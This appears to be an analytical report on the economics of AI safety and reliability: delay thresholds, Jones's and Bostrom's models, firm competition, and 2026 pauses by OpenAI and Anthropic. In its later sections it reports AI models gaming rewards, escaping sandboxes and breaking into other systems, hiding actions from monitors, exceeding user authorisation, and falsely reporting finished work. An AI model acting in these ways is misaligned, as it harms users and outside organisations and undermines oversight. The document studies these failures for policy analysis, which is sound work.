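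A small audit can also miss rare errors. An error that affects 1% of tasks has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100. If each occurrence costs $5,000, missing the error does little harm, since a check that catches 80% of occurrences is worth only $40 per task. If each occurrence costs $1 million, the same check is worth $8,000 per task, and a clean audit could lead the firm to skip the check.

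Developers can make checking cheaper by training models to indicate when they may be wrong. *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It* (Bryan and Gans, 2026) finds that training for the highest average accuracy is generally not best when people verify a model's predictions and combine them with other information.

For example, one model might be right 90% of the time but give no warnings. Another might be right 88% of the time and flag 15% of its answers, including all the wrong ones. If a perfect check costs $50 and an uncaught error costs $1,000, users of the first model should check every answer, at $50 each. Users of the second need to check only the flagged answers, which costs an average of $7.50 per answer.

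## Whether a very large upside argues for more caution or less

The failures costed so far spoiled a task or, at worst, damaged a company. Advanced AI could do far more good or harm than any single task. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. If he is right, each month of delay means losing a month of very large benefits. But a catastrophe that ended those benefits would take away every later month of them too, so the same upside also seems to be a reason for caution.

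### How much safety a delay has to buy

Suppose AI will bring benefits worth g a year for T years, unless a catastrophe at the start destroys them all. Waiting D years gives up D years of benefits. If the wait also cuts the chance of catastrophe by Δ, it is worthwhile when roughly

Δ > D/T.

If the benefits would last 50 years, a one-year delay has to cut the risk by about 2 percentage points to be worthwhile, and a one-month delay by about 0.17 points.

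The annual benefit g doesn't affect how much a delay must reduce risk to break even, because it multiplies both the cost of waiting and the value of safety. At $1 trillion a year, a one-year delay costs $1 trillion and each percentage point of risk removed is worth $500 billion, so the delay must reduce risk by two percentage points. At $10 trillion a year, both figures are ten times as high, so the required reduction is the same.

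With a discount rate of 5% a year, the threshold rises to about 5 points, because delaying means losing the first year of benefits, which is worth the most after discounting.

This argument assumes that the benefits end on a fixed date, that the extra time is spent on safety, and that nobody else launches in the meantime. If the benefits would instead last 50 years whenever they began, the only losses from waiting would come from discounting and the deaths of people who might have benefited.

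The formula also assumes that a catastrophe destroys only what AI would have added. If it also destroys what people already have, worth W a year, the threshold falls to about

(D/T) × g/(g + W).

For a one-year delay over a 50-year horizon, the threshold is 0.2 points if AI adds a tenth of what people already have, 1 point if it adds an equal amount, and 1.8 points if it adds ten times as much. A bigger upside therefore favours speed, but only up to a limit, because the threshold never exceeds 2 points.

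The size of the upside matters much more when safety requires money than when it requires delay. A research programme that costs $600 billion and lowers the risk by one percentage point is a poor investment if the benefits are worth $1 trillion a year, but an excellent one if they are worth $10 trillion a year. Delaying a year for the same reduction in risk is a mistake in both cases. A very large upside is therefore a stronger reason to spend heavily on safety while development continues than to stop development.

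Ordinary task failures call for a different calculation, because a firm can keep improving its agent after launch, whereas a catastrophe of the kind described here would leave nothing to improve.

### What is extra income worth?

So far, ten times the benefit has been ten times as good. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, drops that assumption. In his first model, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, lets AI raise economic growth to 10% a year, but every year of using it carries a fixed risk of human extinction. Society should keep using it as long as

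value of a year of life / annual consumption ≤ growth rate / annual risk of extinction.

A year of an average American's life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times annual consumption of $40,000. If the annual risk from AI is 1%, people should use it until a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. The ratio rises as they get richer, so they should eventually stop. If the risk is 2%, the threshold is five times annual consumption, which the ratio already exceeds, so they should never start. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate how sensitive the answer is.

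How long AI should run depends on γ, a measure of how fast extra income loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is higher, well-being approaches a ceiling that no amount of income can raise. At an annual risk of 1%, Jones gets these results:

| γ | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
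| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Population size and the discount rate cancel in this model, as g did in the delay threshold, because they scale what people gain and what they could lose by the same factor.

Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble at the moment of launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting for faster growth, for infinite consumption, and for each of these combined with a doubling of life expectancy to 200 years:

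| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption justifies barely more risk than 10% growth. On a scale where death is 0 and life at today's American living standard is 6, life with infinite consumption is only 7. People would accept up to a one-in-seven risk of death to get there if their incomes would otherwise not grow. But ordinary growth would give them half of that gain, after discounting, so the acceptable risk falls to one in 14.

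### Why longer lives favour speed

Extra income is worth less to people the more they already have, but in Jones's model an extra year of life at a given standard of living keeps its value however long people live. If nobody discounted the future, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify an extinction risk of up to 50%. This is why the values in the last two columns of the table are so much higher when γ is 2 or 3.

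Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but rises from 30% to 91% if it does.

The case for speed in Jones's model depends more on a medical breakthrough than on wealth, and nobody knows whether AI would produce one. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse. Those people would accept less risk than his table allows.

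The second model compares launching with never launching. Jones notes that it may be better to wait while safety work lowers the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the model to cover waiting. An error in the original code produced wrong answers about when to pause. In the version corrected in August 2025, a pause is best in some cases.

### How much should society spend?

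Two years later, Jones took it for granted that someone will develop advanced AI and asked how much to spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, derives a rule for s, the share of national income that should go to reducing the risk:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. An average American's remaining years are valued at about $10 million. Dividing that by annual consumption of $56,000 gives a value of life of roughly 180. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

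That is Jones's cautious estimate. His full model has a baseline in which the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and a whole year's national income would remove half of that half. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change from the baseline | Best annual spending |
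|---|---|
| None | 15.8% of GDP |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's national income removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Remaining life worth $15 million instead of $10 million | 20.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The $15 million case includes some of AI's benefits, such as longer lives. It supports the earlier point about money and time, because a larger upside raises the best amount to spend on safety.

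Jones compares these startling figures with the response to Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, so the comparison shows only that societies have paid such sums before.

The weakest assumption is how effective safety spending is, because nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety research lowers the risk of extinction. In the baseline, the first dollar returns about three dollars' worth of safety. If spending were five times less effective, the first dollar would return only 60 cents, and the best amount to spend under the basic spending rule would be zero. Jones ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and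 zero in a third.

Jones counts only people alive today in these simulations, so his case for spending doesn't rest on concern for future generations. His rule applies to a single gamble that could kill everyone, so a firm can't use it to decide how much to spend on an agent that sometimes gets an invoice wrong.

### Risky surgery or Russian roulette?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) bases his whole argument on the prospect of longer lives. Superintelligence usually means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. Critics compare developing it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal if untreated, since everyone now alive will die without superintelligence.

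Bostrom puts the average person's remaining life at about 40 years. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, the average would be about 1,400 years. Launching it would then lengthen the average life if the risk x of killing everyone satisfied

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below 97%. If people gained only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

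Like Jones's second model, this compares launching now with never launching. The choice looks different when waiting makes the launch safer. For that case, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the following best waiting times, without discounting:

| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
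| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The delay threshold explains the pattern. A person with an average of 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying during a year's wait. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, the first year lowers an initial risk of 20% by two percentage points, which is just about enough to justify waiting. It lowers a 5% risk by only half a point, so waiting is a mistake, and a 50% risk by five points, so waiting is clearly worthwhile.

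Bostrom finds that once life after the launch is good enough, improving it further hardly changes these times, even if it becomes 1,000 or 10,000 times better than life today. Beyond that point, almost everything depends on surviving to enjoy it, so the best time to launch depends on whether waiting or launching is more dangerous.

Adding a 3% discount rate to Bostrom's model lengthens many of the waits. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. Discounting favoured speed in the simple threshold, but it favours delay here because the extra centuries of life are far in the future, while a catastrophe would deprive people of years they are about to live. If life after the launch were much better than life now, discounting would favour speed in this model too.

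### When to pause

Bostrom also expects safety work to progress fastest in the first weeks or months after the system exists, when researchers can test it directly and use it to help with the research. Before then, they have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. He expects progress to slow as the easier problems run out.

In many of the settings he tries, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly, then pause before deploying it widely, usually for some months or a few years. A pause of the same length earlier in development improves safety less.

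The length of the pause should also depend on what testing finds. In another version of the model, nobody knows the initial risk, and a system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Such tests can expose a very risky system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are also useless if the people in charge would launch regardless of the results.

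### Objections to Bostrom's argument

The most common criticism is that Bostrom counts only people already alive. Extinction would also prevent all future lives, and including them changes T greatly. If humanity could flourish for another million years, a one-year delay would be worthwhile even if it cut the risk by just one in a million. Bostrom leaves future lives out on purpose, and his own 2003 work showed that counting them can justify very long delays. Defenders of the paper reply that voters and governments care little about people in future millennia, or even about foreigners alive today, so its outlook is already broader than that of most policy.

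A second difficulty is that most people don't value a 1,400-year life at 35 times a 40-year one. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, as Bostrom acknowledges. He allows for this with a risk-aversion parameter, γ, of 0.26, which he takes from research in health economics but applies to years of life instead of income. In the comparison between launching and never launching, this would lower the acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%. It is doubtful that preferences measured over ordinary lifespans apply to lives lasting centuries.

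The best launch date also differs from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, while young, well-off people lose less by waiting. Jones finds the same split between poor and rich. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favors an earlier launch.

Bostrom does not recommend a policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries, or faster chips might accumulate until the pause ended in a sudden leap. A temporary ban could also become permanent. In the threshold, the first two would reduce Δ, perhaps below zero, and a permanent ban would make D as long as T.

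### Why a firm's answer differs from society's

A firm that delays alone may lose customers as well as a year's income. Suppose two firms can each earn the same income every year for 50 years, with a 10% chance that a catastrophe at launch ends all future income. Each expects 45 years' worth of income (90% of 50) if it launches now. If one waits a year while its rival launches, it permanently loses half its customers. It would then earn only 24.5 years' worth (half of 49) even if the wait made its own product perfectly safe and the rival's launch did no harm, so no improvement in safety could make waiting more profitable than launching now.

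If both firms wait, each keeps its customers and gives up only one year. The delay is then worthwhile once it cuts the risk by 1.8 points. But the firms might still launch immediately, even if both prefer a joint delay, because neither can trust the other to wait.

A delay by one firm may also do little for society, because the public still gets most of the benefits from the rival and still faces the rival's risk. The cautious firm may have given up half its business for a small reduction in total risk.

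Even without a rival, a firm leaves much of the harm out of its calculation. Limited liability caps its owners' financial losses. Extinction would kill them too, so they have a selfish reason to be careful, but they would be weighing only their own lives. A firm that ignores W acts as if the delay threshold were 2 points, even when society's is 1 point or less. A firm also captures only part of the benefits, so it isn't always too hasty, but competition pushes it toward haste.

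Jones expects an inefficient outcome without government intervention, because AI companies' decisions have huge effects on others. He asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research, though he doesn't work out such a tax.

Competition can reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some safety practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such cases. This works for practices that recruits and customers can see and that take little time. Amodei concedes that a company has more influence on others when it is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

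### Where the main players stood in 2026

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI progress because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The breach did little economic damage, but he fears that a more capable group of agents, equally out of control, could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth within 6 to 12 months. People could recover from the breach, but Amodei argues that they might not recover from the same fault in a stronger system.

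Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Bostrom's reasoning about when to pause. Amodei wants outside evaluators with the same access as employees, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an understanding with authoritarian governments.

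Amodei does not estimate how much a two-year delay would reduce the risk. Weighed against 50 years of benefits, the delay would have to cut the risk by about four percentage points to be worthwhile. That would be easy to justify if the risk were 25%, but impossible if it were 3%, since the risk could not fall by four points.

In November, Amodei again rejected a complete halt, because he thinks it would be infeasible, would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would give up great benefits. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI may improve itself.

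Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier" and said the company had been discussing it for weeks, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. He also promised to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI endorsed Amodei's call but doubted that research would slow, and suggested that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Bostrom's model favours holding back a finished system, but this doesn't protect against accidents inside the company. The Hugging Face breach, for example, happened during a test.

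The AI company leaders calling for restraint all have commercial interests in the outcome. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and xAI had raised $20 billion to expand while their leaders were making these calls. A joint slowdown could also protect the companies already in front. That is a reason to look closely at the terms of any agreement, but it doesn't reduce the danger.

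*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter commentary by Alberto, reports that President Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China replied by dismissing Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The Trump administration is less opposed to oversight than to delay. Amodei credits it with a voluntary accord that encourages outside evaluation and a hotline to China for reporting incidents.

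Trump's objection is the two-firm problem with countries in place of firms. It is much stronger if a slowdown would last long enough for China to overtake the United States. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for the West to lose its lead during a slowdown. Amodei is less willing to rely on that, and wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China while companies slow down.

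## What developers and users have spent and given up

An AI company gives up far more when it halts a training run, cancels a release or takes engineers off new products than when it calls for a slower pace, so these decisions are better evidence of what it will sacrifice to avoid errors. They are also easier to see than its total spending on reliability, which is hard to separate out because many of the same engineers and training runs also make its models more capable.

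### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

Most of the record comes from the companies themselves, mainly from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI began releasing Astra in September as GPT-6 Astra. Several of the steps involve reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward when it appears to succeed.

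| When | Step | Trigger | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic undid part of Claude Mythos Preview's training | The model was gaming its rewards | Three days of training |
| April | Anthropic froze changes to its training environments | Flawed environments were arriving faster than it could check them | About a month without changes |
| From April | Anthropic moved staff to security, reliability and privacy | Its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences | About 150 product engineers, and a halt to most new features |
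| August | OpenAI slowed work on Astra | Tests suggested critical hacking ability | Delays to development and release |
| By mid-August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models | The Hugging Face break-in and the Astra tests | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic paused hacking evaluations and riskier training environments | Break-ins by its own models during tests | Several weeks for the training environments |
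| September | OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training reached the internet | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model failed internal safety tests | A planned October release |

Anthropic took the first three steps before it knew that its models had broken into anyone's systems. Most of the later steps followed a break-in or an escape, but OpenAI slowed Astra and shelved its successor because of test results.

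### Errors Anthropic paid to prevent

In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. This is reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn rewards without doing the task. Anthropic went back to a version from before the model had learned these habits, changed the training environments and resumed training.

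By spring, Anthropic was producing new environments, each consisting of a task and a way of grading it, faster than it could check them. Some rewarded cheating and others were broken. Some training runs had also accidentally graded the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. During the month-long freeze, Anthropic rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use.

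Anthropic had a commercial reason to do this work, because a model that learns to fool its grader may also deliver bad work to customers. An experiment suggests that the work also protects outsiders. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In tests where another language model simulated the results of every action, the trained model broke out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as bad. Because the tests were simulated, they don't show how often such attacks would happen in real use.

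Moving the engineers was probably cheap compared with what Anthropic earns. At an assumed $1 million a year each, 150 engineers cost $37.5 million for three months. That is about 0.2% of the $16.3 billion in revenue that The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports for the first half of 2026. The delayed features may have cost more. Researchers also left their usual work to help. Teams had to meet strict criteria before they could go back, and most had returned by early summer.

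None of this work covered evaluations. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Representative Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, points out that the earliest break-in happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic has said that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

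### What OpenAI bought after the break-in

OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor all other runs in which a model used tools. After the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and then decided case by case which work could resume. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

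OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, or $20,000 for a run that uses $100,000 of computing. If one such run in 1,000 would lead to a break-in without monitoring, and monitoring stops 90% of those break-ins, it pays for itself when a break-in costs OpenAI more than about $22 million. Hugging Face alone asked OpenAI for more than four times that amount in computing power.

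A monitor also needs people to act on its warnings. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, staff should pause a run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. In the September incident, the system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If that alert was top priority, staff took much longer than the rules allowed.

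During the 11-day pause that followed, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October without internet access. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that Bun and many other programs use, so the search also helped people with no connection to OpenAI.

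In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

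The evidence on whether OpenAI's spending made its models safer is mixed. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and recorded how often a model attacked the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But the UK AI Security Institute, also using simulations, found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain. OpenAI designed its test around a failure it already knew about, so Astra's success on it doesn't show that the model won't carry out other kinds of attack.

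OpenAI warns that its monitors may stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. If a monitor wrongly stopped an agent once every 1,000 hours on average, it would interrupt about 4% of 40-hour tasks. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's API stops.

### What a pause can cost

OpenAI says its new security standards have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no amount. If a hypothetical new model would add $10 billion a year in revenue, releasing it two weeks late would cost about $385 million. OpenAI's actual loss may be much smaller, because it continued smaller-scale work and a training pause doesn't necessarily delay a release by as long.

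A pause can therefore cost a developer more than the victims of a break-in ever recover, which gives the developer a reason to prevent break-ins even when its legal liability is low. If better security cut the yearly chance of a $385 million delay from 30% to 10%, it would be worth up to $77 million a year to the developer, before counting any compensation. The developer has this incentive only while it expects to pause after a serious incident.

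Competition weakens that expectation. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pause could put the two companies on different release schedules while both prepare to sell shares. The risk of losing customers to a rival makes a shorter pause tempting next time.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to give up when work became difficult, but it was more likely to exceed what the user had authorised, and it didn't always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, called this a trade-off, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

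This trade-off makes it misleading to treat reliability as a single quantity. Suppose a more persistent model raises the chance of completing a $1,000 task from 80% to 90%, but also raises the chance of a harmful unauthorised action from 0.1% to 1%. The higher completion rate is worth an average of $100 per task. The added risk costs more than that if each harmful action does over about $11,000 in damage. A customer who bears only a fifth of the damage would still prefer the persistent model until the damage per harmful action reached about $56,000.

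OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only the extra income the newer model would have earned. Its decision still counts as prevention, because it acted on test results before the public could use the model. OpenAI had commercial and reputational reasons for caution, since customers would have had trouble trusting an agent that misreported its work, and another incident so soon after the earlier ones would have been embarrassing.

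### Pressure to do less

There is also a trade-off between reliability and the cost of running a model. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code to go through 80 files and fix what it could. The agent reported finishing all 80 but had opened only 11. The story is an anecdote about one job and reached Fortune through the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

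Aditya Singhal, who works on AI agents at Amazon, blames training when models do less than users asked. People who grade models' answers tend to prefer longer ones, so models learn to write at length, which is expensive. Developers then train the models to be concise, and if they push too hard, the models skip some of the work without telling the user. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio agrees that the pressure to save computing power can conflict with users' instructions.

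The best evidence for this explanation is an April complaint about Claude Code. Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, examined nearly 7,000 sessions and concluded that the tool had become lazy. Anthropic attributed this to several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. This shows that saving computing power can accidentally reduce quality, but not that Anthropic knowingly accepted worse work to save money.

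Skipping work can save very little compared with what the user loses. If it costs $1 to process a file properly, skipping 69 files saves $69. If 5% of those files each contain a fault that will cost the user $500, the expected loss is $1,725. A user who believes the report has no reason to object, and under a flat subscription the developer keeps the savings.

Developers also face pressure not to pause development. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Axios noted in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change cost Anthropic nothing at the time and may spare it an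 expensive pause later.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for security, safeguards and alignment, and says that many of them will need large efforts across the company. Goals are a weaker commitment than a promise to stop. But the month-long freeze and the staff move came after Anthropic had dropped that promise, so the promise was a poor guide to what the company would do. In mid-August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report, but it kept some of its riskier training environments switched off.

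Anthropic's share prospectus provides similarly mixed evidence. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads it as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone and playing down how much the company would pay for safety. The Indian Express reports that, according to the same filing, Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. A prospectus has to appeal to investors, so the delay is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than the filing's tone. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This duty allows the company to spend money on protecting third parties but sets no minimum.

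### How much users let agents do unchecked

VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked organisations in July and August whether they let AI agents change production systems, the ones customers rely on, without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that among organisations deploying autonomous agents, the share that already allowed some changes with only automated checks, or were building systems to allow this within a year, fell from 75% to 56% in one month.

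In August, the answers from these organisations were:

| Production changes without human review | Share |
|---|---|
| Already allow some | 32% |
| Plan to within a year | 24% |
| Expect to keep human review | 42% |

The share that expected to keep human review had been only 20% in July. But the August survey had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 came from organisations that deploy agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine points, and these were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. The July and August surveys also questioned different people. August's group included more people with the final say on AI purchases, although the share fell among them too, from 88% to 61%.

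The survey doesn't show why respondents became more cautious, but 61% of those who test AI before deployment said that something had passed their automated tests and then failed in front of customers in the previous year. This could happen even with good tests. If a firm released 1,000 changes a year and each had a one in 1,000 chance of failing this way, the firm would have a 63% chance of at least one such failure.

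Spending plans hardly changed between July and August. When asked which kind of reliability spending would grow most over the next year, 30% of respondents chose human review in August, compared with 31% in July. Another 26% chose tools for observing agents in use, 21% chose automated testing and 11% expected no increase. Over the same month, the share using OpenAI's testing tools rose from 31% to 59%. Respondents seem to want automated checks in addition to human approval, and for many firms that approval may just mean keeping their current reviewers.

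When work piles up, people may not act on what they say about human review. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review became less common as output grew. A firm that intends to keep human approval can still fall behind in the same way.

A Kore.ai survey of over 400 IT leaders whose organisations run agents suggests that many firms already have too little oversight. IT Brew reports that 82% said agents were taking consequential actions without proper human oversight, and 93% said reversing agents' improper actions had cost significant money. Kore.ai sells software for running and managing agents, so it gains if firms believe they have a problem. Respondents also decided for themselves what counts as "proper" oversight, so the 82% doesn't measure how much work goes unchecked.

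Some users knowingly give up protection to save time or effort. Nolan reports that Matt Shumer, an investor, lost almost all the files on his Mac to an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol. He had given it fewer safety restrictions than normal and let it work for more than an hour before stopping it.

### How the record compares with the three cases

If the case for heavy spending is right, developers should pay to remove failures their customers would notice. Anthropic's February rollback and its month-long freeze fit this well, since both came before any known incident and improved the product. It is harder to explain this way why both companies left evaluations poorly monitored until agents had broken into other organisations. They then extended their monitoring within weeks, so money probably hadn't stopped them from doing it earlier.

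If the case for light spending is right, interruptions should be short and repairs quick, and most of the pauses were like that. OpenAI stopped, fixed the problems it found and restarted, much as a team at Google stops releasing features when its error budget runs out. But a break-in at another company is too serious to count against an error budget like an ordinary failure. OpenAI's second pause came less than two months after the first, which suggests that the first repairs were too narrow.

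The gaps in safeguards give some support to the argument that high returns lead to unchecked deployment. One gap was in evaluations, which no customer pays for, and outsiders bear much of the damage if an agent escapes from one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes another gap, in which filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons did not cover those conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Such gaps can come from a mistake as easily as from a decision to save money. And if high returns always outweighed caution, neither company would have held back training or releases while demand was growing so fast.

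Regulation seems to have mattered less than the incidents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its safety practices meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. But when it slowed Astra in August, it was following its own Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, and it told the US government voluntarily. The companies attribute the other pauses to incidents or to what they found in their models, not to a legal order.

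Reputation is harder to separate from commercial value, because customers and investors react to the same break-ins. The timing suggests publicity mattered. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI tightened its monitoring after an attack that Hugging Face had already made public. Some of the new spending is ongoing. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment check before staff can use it internally, and the monitoring adds a cost to every run it covers. If the companies were mainly protecting their reputations, they will be tempted to cut these costs once public attention moves on.
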